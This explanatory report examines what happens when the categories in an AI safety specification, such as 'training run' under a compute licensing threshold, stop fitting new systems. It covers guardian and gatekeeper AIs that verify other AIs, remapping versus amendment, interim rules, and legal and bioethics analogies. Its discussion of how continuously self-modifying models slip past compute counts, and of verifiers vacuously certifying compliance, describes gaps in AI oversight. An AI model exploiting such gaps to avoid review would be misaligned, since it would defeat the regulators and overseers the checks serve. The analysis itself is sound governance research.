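# Who may restate an AI safety specification when its categories stop fitting the world

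## How a safety specification can lose its categories

A safety specification states, in a formal language or in ordinary words, which effects of an AI system are acceptable. Examples are "No patient receives more than the maximum dose" and a page of prose listing what a company's AI model must refuse to do. Some researchers want one AI system to enforce such specifications on others. Any specification relies on categories, such as patients, doses, owners and models, and it constrains anything only while those categories apply to the world. A new science or technology can leave them with nothing definite to apply to. Someone then has to restate the rule in new concepts, and the new wording determines what the rule forbids from then on.

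### World model, specification and verifier

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe in detail how a specification could bind an AI system. They argue that tests alone cannot give strong assurance, because testers may miss the failure that matters, and they want AI systems to have a quantitative guarantee produced by three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification describes which of those effects are acceptable. The verifier checks the modelled effects against the specification and produces a proof, or at least a bound on the probability of a violation.

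Their formal version starts from a set *S* of world states, a set *A* of actions and a set *O* of observations. A policy π is the AI system's rule for choosing its next action. A world model *m* takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next (a set, so that the model can represent ignorance). The specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. This number could be the probability that nobody comes to harm, for example. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, *m*), and the system passes if the result falls in a permitted range.

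The specification depends on the world model, so the guarantee holds only relative to that model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research plan for the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), explains that a proof requires a specification, and that a specification of physical safety requires a model of the environment. The plan's sample specification sets a maximum probability of one in ten thousand that at least one individual is harmed with the AI controller running but would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. That formula contains a set of individuals and a predicate, "Harmed", and the model has to supply both. If the model's categories stop fitting the world, the proof remains mathematically valid but no longer establishes anything about safety.

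Accounting for uncertainty about the world model does not solve this problem. Dalrymple and colleagues do allow for error: if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, a policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a hundred steps, that is about 90%. But this bound assumes that someone can check at the end whether the policy satisfied the specification. The formal definition also fixes *S*, the set of states, before it introduces any world model, so all the models share the same states. Assigning probabilities to several models therefore hedges against surprises about what happens next, but not against having the wrong list of things that can happen. A designer could choose states so fine-grained, down at the level of physics, that *S* never needs replacing,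 but the difficulty would then be in defining which arrangements of matter count as an injured person.

### Guardian systems

A guardian system is an AI system that checks or blocks the actions of other AI systems against a safety specification. *OSGuard* (2026) describes a modest existing example, a guardrail for AI agents that operate a computer. It receives the user's instruction, the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action, and labels the action allowed, unrelated or unsafe. When it blocks an action, the agent gets a short explanation and tries again. According to *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026), researchers increasingly use guard models of this general kind, some of which run executable checks against safety requirements.

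*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a more ambitious guardian, a "Scientist AI" that models the world and answers questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. It would form a probability distribution over the plausible interpretations of a specification, then estimate the chance that another AI's output violates at least one of them. If that chance were too high, the guardian would reject the output.

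ARIA's programme was the most ambitious institutionally. Dalrymple called his guardian a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of an autonomous agent and keep it within agreed guardrails. Humans would audit every change to the models and specifications in a version control system, which records each edit. He hoped that a successful demonstration would lead to a global scientific consensus and eventually to an agreement among all the main developers to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

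ARIA has since changed course. In a 2025 ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so a dedicated team building specialised AI for the workflow no longer seemed worth the money. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in a new thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme moved £18 million from fine-tuning AI models to verification tools, and now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity.

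There is therefore little reason to expect a worldwide gatekeeper soon, but the problem of categories does not depend on one, and it may become more pressing as proofs become easier to produce. Ammann expects that as proof search scales up, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which humans must read and audit. A machine can check a proof, but this does not establish whether the words in the theorem still mean anything.

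### A rule about training runs

Dalrymple describes an ontology as a list of the kinds of entities in the world and their possible relationships; here the term also covers their properties. He wanted his programme to have a "meta-ontology" rather than one fixed list. A meta-ontology is a general framework, like differential equations, in which people can write many different models. This makes an ontology easier to replace, but it does not determine which new term should replace an old one.

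An ontological shift is a change in the ontology that leaves some of the specification's terms without a definite application. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes the corresponding problem for an AI system's own goals. Many scientific changes do not cause this problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that people keep their values through major changes in physics because they do not define those values at the level that changes. For example, a rule against breaking someone's leg still applies after physicists discover a new particle. Rules about a young technology, written in that technology's own vocabulary, seem much more vulnerable to such shifts.

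From here on, this report uses an invented example in which a guardian system watches over large computing centres and blocks any unlicensed training run of 10²⁶ or more operations. Dalrymple and colleagues list a similar application, managing a computing centre, with compliance with compute caps as part of the specification. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defines training compute as the number of operations needed to train a model, and reports that regulators increasingly use thresholds of this sort. The guardian's world model contains developers, licences, chips and training runs. In that world model, a run has a beginning, an end and a count of operations, and the AI model it produces does not change afterwards.

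Suppose the guardian forecasts that an unlicensed job will use 8 × 10²⁵ operations and lets it start, but the job ends up using 1.3 × 10²⁶. The forecast was wrong, and the error may be grave. But everyone can still say, in the rule's own terms, that an unlicensed run went over the limit, so engineers should fix the forecast and leave the rule unchanged.

Suppose a developer spends 9 × 10²⁵ operations on a large run and, some weeks later, another 2 × 10²⁵ on fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Together they exceed the limit, but it is unclear whether they count as one run or two. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends counting only the large run, though a stricter regulator could add them up. The term "training run" is vague here in the way that Dalrymple and colleagues call "harm" vague, because people disagree in edge cases about whether someone has suffered it.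 Someone can rule on a borderline case, or the guardian can block whatever breaks the rule on some plausible reading, as the Scientist AI would. Either way, the term still works for the great majority of runs, which nobody disputes.

Then a company deploys a different sort of system. It starts with a small, freely available model, far below the limit, that learns continuously while in use by altering its own weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour). The company's whole fleet shares what it learns and performs 10²⁴ operations a day, most of which both answer users and drive the learning. Whether the system ever reaches the limit of 10²⁶ operations depends on what counts as the training run. If each change to the weights is a separate run, no run will come near the limit. If the run began on the day the fleet went into service, it reaches the limit on day 100. If the run includes only the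 operations that would stop if learning were switched off, and these are one per cent of the total, it takes 10,000 days, or more than 27 years.

More data would not help, since even an observer with a perfect log of every operation would not know which number to compare with 10²⁶. Ruling on a borderline case would not help much either, because continuous learners include no clear cases to compare it with, as there are with fine-tuning. The category no longer identifies anything. The line between this failure and ordinary vagueness is not sharp, and someone could argue that the fleet is one very large borderline case.

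The guardian's reaction depends on how the rule happens to be drafted. Suppose the formal rule is that every training run using 10²⁶ or more operations has a licence. In logic, a universal statement about an empty class is true, so if the world model finds no runs in the fleet, the verifier returns a valid proof of compliance on day 100 and every day after. The verdict is the same as it would be for real compliance. A guardian that works with conditional probabilities has a different problem. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that its estimates become undefined when the scenario in the question has effectively zero probability, and suggests that the guardrail reject such questions, especially where harm could result. One design may therefore approve every continuous learner and another may stop them all, without anyone having chosen either outcome.

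The example is more plausible than it was a few years ago. An undated article in Lawfare describes continual learning as a model's ability to update its encoded information during use, and reports that computer scientists had yet to make it robust enough for large language models. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning (training by reward), argues that deployed systems ought to learn continually. It contrasts periodic retraining, which leaves separate runs that a regulator could count, with a learner that controls when and how it updates. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), an open model with 27 billion parameters received its own weights, its graded answers and the ability to run itself. It edited the weights and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had never seen. The method involves no training and uses only forward passes, the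 same computation as answering a question. One such edit is much less than a fleet that learns all day, but a count of training operations would have missed the improvement.

### Restating the rule

The computing centres still need a rule. Someone might propose that a system needs a licence once it has performed 10²⁶ operations while its weights were open to change. That would be a remapping, which restates an existing rule in new concepts and is meant to keep what the rule required. An amendment is a deliberate change in what the rule requires, such as lowering the limit to 10²⁵. The authorising body is whoever had the right to adopt the original specification and may amend it. Remapping authority is the recognised power to make a remapping binding on the guardian system, and it need not belong to the authorising body.

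Old-fashioned training continues after the new systems arrive. If a laboratory trains a model for three months with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and then freezes it, both the old and the new categories can describe and decide the case. This is a shared case, and any honest remapping should require a licence for it. The continuously learning fleet is a residual case, which the remapping has to decide because the old categories do not.

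Testing a remapping on the cases that the old and new rules share leaves a lot open. A rival to the proposal above might count only the operations that would disappear without the learning. An ordinary run serves no users while it lasts, so the two counts coincide, and both proposals agree with the old rule about every frozen model ever trained. Both would therefore be presented as changing nothing. On the fleet, however, the counts differ by a factor of a hundred. The company needs a licence after 100 days under the first proposal, but only after 27 years under the second.

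Who may choose between the possible wordings: the authorising body, a panel of technical experts, a court, the company that runs the guardian, or the guardian itself? Is the chosen wording a restatement of the rule, or an amendment presented as one? And how could an outsider check, when the old wording no longer gives an answer to compare with the new one?

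## Establishing that the categories have failed, and what to enforce meanwhile

Before anyone chooses between new wordings of the training-run rule, someone has to establish that the old wording has stopped working. This is hard because the guardian may keep certifying the fleet of continuous learners as compliant. The guardian also has to decide what to enforce on the fleet until a new wording exists.

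### Signs that a category has failed

One way to notice that the categories have failed is to have the guardian check, as it runs, whether incoming observations are consistent with its mathematical model. Ammann describes this run-time monitoring as a way to bring possible safety problems to people's attention as they emerge. Dalrymple and colleagues also want designers to represent where each piece of a world model applies. In their example of a self-driving car, monitors check whether the assumptions about the car's operating conditions still hold. If those assumptions fail, a backup system takes over, with a more restricted specification and weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

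Current world models often lack what such checks need. *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) points out that these models predict well but often leave out the operational assumptions and limits behind a safety claim.

Accurate predictions can even hide the failure. Suppose the guardian classes the fleet as "serving users", an activity it models well. It will predict the fleet's power use and network traffic accurately, so comparing observations with predictions will reveal nothing unusual. But an unwritten assumption no longer holds, namely that a model's weights stay fixed once its training run ends. Had the engineers written it down, they could have tested it easily by recording a fingerprint of the weights each day (a short code computed from the file) and checking whether it changed. A designer should therefore list the facts that allow each term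 in the specification to apply, and monitor those facts directly. For "training run", the list would include a start, an end, frozen weights afterwards, and a clear division between training the model and serving users. The list will never be complete, and a changed fingerprint may mean only a routine update, so people should investigate an alarm before concluding that the category has failed.

People who build new systems will often know that the categories have failed before any monitor does. Their reports deserve attention and some suspicion. *Structuring Techlaw* (Crootof and Ard, 2021) notes that many people have an incentive to describe a new thing as lying outside existing law, either to escape regulation or to promote new rules. The fleet's operator might insist that it does not train models, or a rival that wants to be rid of licences might insist that the whole licensing scheme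 has collapsed.

Contradictory rulings are another sign that a category has failed. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) describes an Illinois Supreme Court ruling that railway lines were public thoroughfares, so a railway had no duty to fence out its neighbours' animals. A later case held that the lines were not public thoroughfares, and the railway won again. In a Tennessee divorce, the trial judge treated the couple's frozen embryos as children and gave the wife custody, the appeal court ordered joint control, and the state's supreme court decided that the embryos were neither persons nor property. Judges also disagree about ordinary words, so a conflict alone is weak evidence that a category has failed. It is stronger evidence when the disputed case is typical of the new technology and each side can fit its reading to every earlier decision.

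A guardian could look for such conflicts without waiting for a court, by applying every plausible reading of a term and comparing the verdicts. For the fleet, the verdicts range from a licence after 100 days to no licence ever. The term has probably failed when every continuous learner produces this much disagreement, though the same disagreement over one strange job might be a borderline case.

### Failed categories and other kinds of trouble

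Technology can upset a rule while leaving its categories intact. In *Does Technology Require New Law?*, Friedman (2001) distinguishes changes in the cost of breaking or enforcing a rule, changes in the facts that justified it, and changes in the facts that the law implicitly assumed. According to him, only the last kind can make legal concepts "obsolete, even meaningless".

Bennett Moses gives a finer classification of the problems a new technology can create for law. The technology may need a law of its own. It may be unclear how existing rules apply to it. Those rules may cover too much or too little. Or a rule may be obsolete because people no longer do what it regulates, because its justification has gone, or because enforcing it now costs too much.

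Most of the uncertainty she describes is about which category a new thing belongs in, such as whether software is a good or a service. But sometimes a category fails because the features that defined it no longer occur together. Before in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Afterwards these could be two women, and a rule that gave custody to "the mother" no longer identified one person. "Training run" fails in the same way, because features that occur together in an ordinary run are separated in the fleet.

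The problem is different if better algorithms let a laboratory train an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations. The rule clearly requires no licence, but that may be a bad result. Crootof and Ard give the real example of the Audio Home Recording Act, a 1992 American statute on digital copying. It left out recordings saved to a computer's hard drive, so it did not apply to MP3 players, and within six years it had lost its practical effect. Its terms were still clear, but they did not cover most of what people had begun to do. Such a rule needs an amendment, and anyone who changes it and calls the change remapping is making a decision that belongs to the authorising body.

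Crootof and Ard distinguish three levels of uncertainty. Application uncertainty is about whether and how the existing law applies, normative uncertainty is about whether the law still achieves its aims, and institutional uncertainty is about who should answer these questions. For example, it may be unclear whether a speed limit applies to a driverless car. If the limit was meant to allow for slow human reactions, there may be no reason to apply it to the car, but if it was meant to save fuel, there is. A court, a legislature and a road-safety agency each lack something they would need to settle the matter. Crootof and Ard warn that judgements about what the law should do can pass, by accident or by design, as neutral findings about what it covers.

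Bennett Moses, drawing on the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, thinks better drafting could not avoid these problems. Adding a definition can reduce doubt about whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles, but no definition protects a rule against changes that nobody foresaw. She concludes that a legal system needs institutions that can respond to such changes.

### The power to declare a failure

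Someone must therefore be able to declare officially that a term has failed. This power and remapping authority can go wrong in different ways, which is a reason not to give both to the same holder, even though the same expertise seems relevant to both.

Falsely declaring that a category has failed reopens a settled rule. Suppose a developer dislikes the limit of 10²⁶ operations and has no hope of persuading the authorising body to raise it. If the developer can get "training run" declared meaningless, perhaps by pointing to fine-tuning jobs that were only ever borderline, the whole limit is up for negotiation. Refusing to declare a real failure keeps a rule in force after its categories have stopped fitting, which suits the fleet's operator, who would like nothing to change. Anyone who can both declare failures and rewrite rules can declare a failure whenever they want to change a rule,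 and ignore one whenever they like the current result.

Separating the powers removes only part of this temptation, because the way someone describes a failure already favours certain remedies. Crootof and Ard borrow a classroom example from Kiel Brennan-Marquez: one set of laws covers houses, another covers boats, and then someone invents the houseboat. Calling this an overlap strengthens the case for clarifying the existing laws, while calling it a gap strengthens the case for writing a new one. A body that could only declare failures would still have this influence over whoever writes the new wording.

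Two limits would make false declarations less tempting and less harmful. The first would require the declaring body to name the failed term, a typical new case, and two readings that agree on every settled case but disagree on the new one. The fleet passes this test easily. The cheap but dangerous model fails it, because no reading of the old rule would require a licence. The second limit would suspend the old rule for residual cases only. A laboratory that trains an ordinary model above the limit would still need its licence, whatever anyone had declared about continuous learners, so it would gain nothing by stirring up doubt. With the second limit, wrongly refusing to declare is probably the worse error, because the guardian would keep certifying something it has not assessed.

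### The 14-day rule and embryo models

Embryo researchers have faced a failure of this sort. The 14-day rule forbids experiments that let an intact human embryo develop past day 14 or past the appearance of the primitive streak, whichever comes first. The streak is a line of cells that forms just before the nervous system begins to develop. *Addressing the ethical issues raised by synthetic human entities with embryo-like features* (Aach, Lunshof and colleagues, 2017) traces the rule to a series of commissions that began in 1979. The commissions mainly wanted to rule out any chance that an embryo could feel pain during an experiment. An embryo has no neural tissue before the streak appears, so stopping there left a margin of safety. The commissions did not think either landmark mattered morally in itself. Some members also considered it important that an earlier embryo can still split into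 twins, and so may not yet be an individual. Not everyone agreed with the rule, but it gave laboratories an exact stopping point.

Then biologists found that human stem cells, when confined to small patterned patches and treated with a signalling protein, organise themselves and form something recognisable as a primitive streak. These patches were not intact embryos, so the rule did not cover them. Aach and colleagues foresaw a harder case. By printing layers of cells in the right arrangement, a laboratory might build a structure that develops nervous tissue without ever forming a streak. The 14-day limit would not help either, because the count starts at fertilisation and such a structure is made without it. Aach and colleagues compared the rule to a stop sign on a highway at a time when people were learning to drive off-road. Moving the limit to an earlier or later stage would not solve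 the problem, because engineers might bypass that stage too.

They had run into this problem in their own laboratory. In 2011 they injected human stem cells into mouse embryos whose original cells they had removed, and realised that a successful experiment might produce a primitive heart that fed a primitive brain. They found no clear direction in the guidelines, so they asked their institution's oversight committee. After careful study, the committee concluded that the experiments broke no existing guideline, so the work could continue under the rules as written, and asked to hear about further developments. The researchers later stopped, largely because they could not get nutrients into the tissue.

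They proposed replacing the stop sign with a perimeter fence, a limit that would apply wherever a structure acquires a feature that directly raises moral concern, such as the nerve tissue and function needed to feel pain, however it got there. Working out the limits would involve listing the features that people consider significant in embryos, asking which of them still matter in artificial structures and in what combinations, and identifying the biology underneath each one. This comes closer to the purpose of the old rule but is harder to apply, because a streak is much easier to see than a capacity for pain. Other commentators had noticed a circularity as well. To find out how closely a model resembles a real embryo at the streak stage, researchers would need to study real embryos in experiments that the 14-day rule prohibits.

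Aach and colleagues called for wide-ranging inquiries led by researchers and bioethicists, as an alternative to a commission to set limits, and did not claim the authority to redraw the line themselves. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), a professional body whose guidelines give way to local law, did redraw it, using a different criterion. Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, explain that the ISSCR's 2021 guidelines sorted the models by the cell types they contained. An "integrated" model had the cells that form the embryo proper and all the supporting lineages, including those that form the placenta, and needed full specialised review. Researchers normally only had to report a "non-integrated" model.

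That division lasted four years. Biologists built models that skipped an early stage, and some of them developed elaborate embryo-like structures without any placental cells. Under the 2021 wording, these counted as non-integrated and did not need full review. Clark and colleagues describe this as growing difficulty in interpreting the guidelines, which was true only for some models. Where a complex model clearly lacked placental cells, the wording was clear, but the society no longer liked the result. In Bennett Moses's terms, the rule had become under-inclusive.

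The ISSCR's executive appointed Clark and her co-authors as a working group, and most of them worked in stem-cell or developmental biology. After consulting widely, the same group found that the integrated/non-integrated distinction had stopped being useful and wrote its replacement. The society then adopted most of the group's recommendations. Every spatially organised three-dimensional human model now needs specialised review, with a time limit tied to the developmental stage under study. The group's proposal moved several existing three-dimensional types from reporting to full review and exempted flat patterned colonies, the sort of structure that had prompted the 2017 paper.

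The new boundary is also unclear in places. Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, observe that committees review one protocol at a time, so a laboratory that develops the parts of a model in separate projects could put off specialised review until a late stage. They add that the guidelines give no criteria for when a partial model has become an embryo model, and do not connect the new limits to the ethical principles set out at the start of the document. The missing connection to principles matters for the next revision. People can restate the 14-day rule for new objects because its drafters recorded why they chose the primitive streak as a marker.

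Governments meanwhile differ on whether to treat stem cell-based embryo models as embryos. According to a 2026 review, *Human stem cell-based embryo models*, most countries do not regard current models as embryos, but Australian law and a proposal from the Dutch Health Council treat some of them as equivalent. Japan's 2026 national guidelines, described in *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight* (Kamisato and Akutsu, 2026), treat current models as distinct from embryos, prohibit using the models for reproduction and allow for revision as the science advances.

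A guardian system is in a worse position than an oversight committee when it meets something its guidelines never anticipated. The committee can say so, ask for updates and wait, but the guardian returns a verdict unless its designers have given it those options.

### Four interim rules

Months or years may pass between the declaration and the new wording, and during that time the guardian needs an interim rule for residual cases. Waiting favours one side, as Crootof and Ard point out about cost-benefit analysis, which people often recommend as a neutral alternative to a presumption for or against regulation. The analysis takes time, and if nobody regulates until it is complete, the presumption in favour of the technology applies by default.

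The guardian could keep applying the old wording literally. This is predictable and gives nobody new discretion, but the outcome then depends on how somebody happened to phrase the rule before the problem existed. Crootof and Ard describe experts on the law of war who reasoned that civilian data is not a civilian "object", because an object is visible and tangible and data is neither. On the experts' reading, an army may not destroy a local bank branch but may destroy the bank's records of everyone's accounts. A guardian who read the specification literally would keep passing the fleet indefinitely, and the reasoning would be just as defensible.

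It could instead block whatever it cannot describe. That protects against harms nobody has thought of, but the losses are large if the fleet is already answering doctors' questions when the block takes effect. Blocking also keeps people from gaining the experience they need to write a good replacement, much as the 14-day rule prevented comparison with real embryos. And it rewards developers who can make a new system look like an old one on paper. Its main political advantage is that it hurts a few well-organised companies, which will press for a permanent rule at once.

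Allowing whatever the guardian cannot describe has the opposite advantages and drawbacks. Useful systems keep running, regulators learn from them, and nobody wastes effort on a danger that never occurs. Crootof and Ard recall that in the late 1960s and 1970s some lawyers proposed entire international regimes for weather-modification technologies that never materialised. But the people who would suffer from a bad system are often scattered and hard to organise, so pressure for a permanent rule may be weak. Delay also makes a technology harder to change. Many household appliances and voting machines are open to hackers because no one regulated their security early, and few owners will now pay to replace them. If the fleet runs without restriction for three years, a later rule will have to account for the people who have come to depend on it.

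The backup specification in Dalrymple and colleagues' car example suggests a narrower form of blocking that avoids some of these drawbacks. The guardian could order the operator to freeze the fleet's weights while the fleet continues to serve users. The system would then fit the old categories again, and users would lose the improvements but keep the service. This works only if the system can return to a safe earlier condition, and it does not settle how to count the learning that has already taken place. For systems that learn continuously, it still looks better than a complete block.

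The remaining option is a broad rule that expires. For the next twelve months, for example, any system that changes its own weights in use would need a permit once it had performed 10²⁵ operations. Such a rule deliberately covers too much, on the promise that a more carefully drawn one will soon replace it. American drug law offers some evidence on whether people keep such promises.

### The fentanyl order

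American law controls most drugs by name, so a chemist who slightly altered a controlled molecule could produce an unlisted one. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) added the variants one by one. Prosecutors could also use a 1986 statute on analogues, but they had to show in each case that the new drug was substantially similar to a controlled one. On 6 February 2018 the DEA issued a temporary order that placed a whole class of substances in Schedule I, the strictest category. The class covers every otherwise unlisted substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of chemical change, including substances nobody had yet made. Emergency orders of this kind last two years and can be extended for a third.

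This analogy is loose. The list covered too few drugs, but no category had failed, since everyone could still tell which drugs were on it. The case does show how a broad rule with an expiry date behaves over time.

On the day the order was due to lapse, Congress extended it to May 2021, and later to October 2021. Spending bills then carried it through 2022, and later ones extended it to the end of 2024, to March 2025 and to September 2025. On 16 July 2025, almost seven and a half years after the two-year order began, the HALT Fentanyl Act made the control permanent, with essentially the same chemical definition.

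The official figures on the order's effects are mixed. Congress required a study when it first extended the order, and in 2021 its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, reported that law-enforcement encounters with the newly covered substances had fallen by about 90%, from roughly 7,000 in 2016 and 2017 to fewer than 800 in 2018 and 2019. The order may not be the only cause, since China placed its own class-wide control on fentanyl-type drugs in May 2019. Meanwhile, deaths involving synthetic opioids other than methadone rose from about 28,500 in 2017 to about 70,600 in 2021, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Most of these deaths involved fentanyl itself, which was already illegal to sell on the street and which the order did not cover. So the broad rule seems to have helped discourage new variants, but there is little sign that it reduced the total harm.

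The definition also covers substances that may turn out to be harmless or medically useful, because it depends on a molecule's structure and not on its effects. Scientists had to meet Schedule I requirements to find out which substances these were. In 2021 the Biden administration proposed a quick procedure for releasing individual substances from Schedule I if they proved not to be dangerous. The 2025 Act made research registration easier but left that procedure out.

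The expiry date repeatedly brought the matter back to Congress and produced a study that might not otherwise exist, but it did not produce a more careful line. At each deadline Congress could renew the whole class or let all of it lapse, and a lapse always looked worse. A temporary rule for continuous learners would probably be renewed whole too unless its drafters changed that choice in advance, for example by requiring each renewal to release the kinds of system that had proved harmless and by limiting the number of renewals. They would also have to specify what the guardian does if the last renewal runs out with no new wording agreed, which is a separate question from which version governs jobs already running. Freezing the weights would be a reasonable default, because the operator would still have a service to sell and a strong reason to want a permanent rule.

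## Telling a remapping from an amendment

Whoever rewrites the training-run rule has a reason to call the result a restatement. A restatement requires only remapping authority, but an amendment has to go back to the authorising body, which may be slow or may refuse. Outsiders therefore need a way to check from the wording whether the change is a restatement or an amendment.

### A test in three parts

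The test has three parts. First, the new wording should give the same verdict as the old wording in every case that both cover. Second, in the remaining cases, the new wording should follow the purpose that the authorising body recorded when it adopted the rule. Third, the drafter must list every departure from an old verdict or from the recorded purpose.

A wording with no departures is a remapping. A departure that the drafter lists is a proposed amendment, so the authorising body decides on it, and the rest of the wording can go ahead if it makes sense without that departure. If anyone finds a departure that the drafter did not list, the whole wording should go back to the drafter, since there may be others.

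Suppose the authorising body recorded why it set the limit at 10²⁶ operations. It wanted outside experts to review any unusually capable model before a developer built it, and it counted operations because nobody can measure a model's capability in advance. Three drafters now offer restatements.

Under Restatement A, a system needs a licence once the learning done by it and its ancestors (the earlier models from whose weights it started) totals 10²⁶ operations over any twelve months. An operation counts as learning if the weights could change at the time. Restatement B counts each run separately and treats each change to a deployed system's weights as a separate run. Restatement C is the same as A, but with a limit of 10²⁷. The table gives the verdicts on four cases, the first three of which could already be decided under the old rule.

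| Case | Old rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in three months | Licence | Licence | Licence | No licence |
| Two runs of 6 × 10²⁵ in one year, the second building on the first | No licence | Licence | No licence | No licence |
| One run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ spread evenly over 18 months | Licence | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| A fleet that learns continuously at 10²⁴ operations a day | No definite answer | Licence after 100 days | No licence | No licence |

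Restatement A deals with the fleet as the authorising body would presumably want. But it also affects an ordinary developer who spends 6 × 10²⁵ operations on one model in January and the same amount in August on a successor built from it. The guardian passed both runs under the old rule. Under A, the runs add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶, and the guardian blocks the second unless the developer has a licence. Perhaps it should, since the successor contains the learning from both runs, but A is stricter than the old rule and is therefore an amendment.

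A also relaxes the old rule in a way that is easy to miss. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations spread evenly over 18 months never exceeds 8 × 10²⁵ in any twelve months, so it no longer needs a licence. A drafter who believed that A only tightened the rule would have left this off the list. If the drafter applies the twelve-month count only to systems whose weights change while they serve users, and keeps the old rule for everything else, both departures disappear and no old verdict changes.

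Restatement B passes the first part of the test. Replaying the guardian's whole history under it would produce the same verdicts, so a statistical comparison of old and new verdicts would not detect the problem. Restatement B fails the second part because the fleet can grow more capable without limit and without review. Its drafter could declare this openly, but an exemption for continuous learners would then be a new policy, which only the authorising body can adopt.

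C would change which developers need licences, even if the number issued each year stayed the same. Its drafter might argue that a wider count needs a higher limit to keep the overall burden the same, but under that limit the run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which the guardian used to block, goes ahead unlicensed. So does the fleet that made a restatement necessary, because it performs 3.65 × 10²⁶ operations a year and never reaches C's limit of 10²⁷.

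The narrower version of A is harder to judge. Its drafter chose a window of twelve months, but any window shorter than 100 days would let the fleet run without a licence, and the recorded purpose does not specify a window. The drafter also chose to count every operation performed while the weights were open to change. If only the operations that depend on the learning counted, at one per cent of the total, the fleet would use 3.65 × 10²⁴ a year and never need a licence. Two honest drafters could therefore both claim to follow the purpose and reach opposite verdicts on the main residual case. The test can reveal such a choice but cannot settle it. The authorising body could reduce the difficulty by adopting a tie-break in advance, such as resolving doubtful wording in favour of leaving more systems open to review.

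People can also dispute which cases are shared. A's drafter might say that nobody had ever settled whether the January and August runs were separate, so A only decides a borderline case. The guardian's operator should therefore finalize the list of settled cases before anyone starts drafting.

Recorded purposes can conflict, too. Under the 14-day rule, someone worried about pain would accept an artificial structure that has no nerve tissue and can no longer split into twins, but someone worried about harming an individual would not. The drafter then has to rank the purposes, which the authorising body may never have done.

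### Changing the subject

Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone can revise a concept and still be talking about the same thing. Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), recommended "explication", replacing a vague concept with an exact and more useful one. The new concept had to resemble the old, but he allowed considerable differences. His example was the everyday notion of a fish, which once included whales. Zoologists replaced it with one that left whales out, and could then make more true generalizations about the remaining animals.

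P. F. Strawson objected, in a 1963 essay on Carnap, that this does not help with questions people ask in the old terms. Someone who sighs that they wish they understood the human heart does not want a physiology textbook. Offering an exact scientific concept to a person puzzled about an ordinary one, he argued, changes the subject. A citizen who asked whether the fleet had broken the rule on training runs might have the same complaint if an official answered with the number of operations it had performed in twelve months with its weights open to change.

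Carnap replied that everyday language is like a pocketknife, handy for many jobs, but that special work needs special instruments. This is a good defence of replacing concepts in science, where people can adopt the new concept if it suits them. It is less persuasive to a developer who must obey a new rule they never agreed to.

Herman Cappelen gives a different answer in *Fixing Language* (2018), a book on conceptual engineering, the philosophical study of how to assess and improve concepts. He accepts that a revision usually changes what a word applies to, but argues that topics are coarser than meanings. People often report, correctly, that two speakers said the same thing even though they drew a word's boundaries slightly differently. A conversation can therefore stay on one topic while the meaning of its central term shifts. For instance, astronomers were still talking about planets after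 they redefined the word in 2006 and excluded Pluto.

That may well answer Strawson, but it does not separate remapping from amendment, because a binding rule needs stricter continuity than a conversation does. If a law had required a space agency to send a probe to every planet, the new definition of "planet" would have removed one of the agency's duties while the topic stayed the same. Restatements A, B and C are all about licensing the training of powerful AI, but so is an open amendment that lowers the limit to 10²⁵.

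Michael Prinzing proposed in *The Revisionist's Rubric* (2018) that a revised concept continues the old one if it serves the same function. The second part of the test is similar but uses the recorded purpose instead of the function. Cappelen is sceptical of such proposals because he doubts that most concepts have an identifiable function beyond picking out the things they apply to. He may be right about concepts like "fish", but the purpose of a rule is easier to identify because somebody adopted the rule on a known date and may have written down why. If nobody recorded the reason, the drafter of a remapping has to reconstruct the purpose as well as the wording, and Cappelen's doubt applies in full.

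### Restating statutes

Legislatures have long restated law without meaning to change it, because old statutes pile up until few people can follow them, and nobody wants to reopen every political compromise just to tidy the text. The comparison with remapping is only partial, since people who tidy statutes mostly keep the old concepts and so meet few residual cases. Their experience is therefore most useful for the first and third parts of the test.

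In the United Kingdom, a consolidation bill gathers the law on one subject from many Acts into one. A joint committee of Parliament checks that the bill reproduces the existing law, and Parliament then normally passes it with little debate. Strict reproduction would preserve old mistakes, so the Consolidation of Enactments (Procedure) Act 1949 allows "corrections and minor improvements". These may resolve ambiguities, bring obsolete provisions into line with modern practice, or remove minor anomalies. The Lord Chancellor must set them out in a memorandum that is open to public comment. The joint committee may approve them only if none changes the law so much that Parliament ought to enact it separately, and the Lord Chancellor and the Speaker of the House of Commons must also agree.

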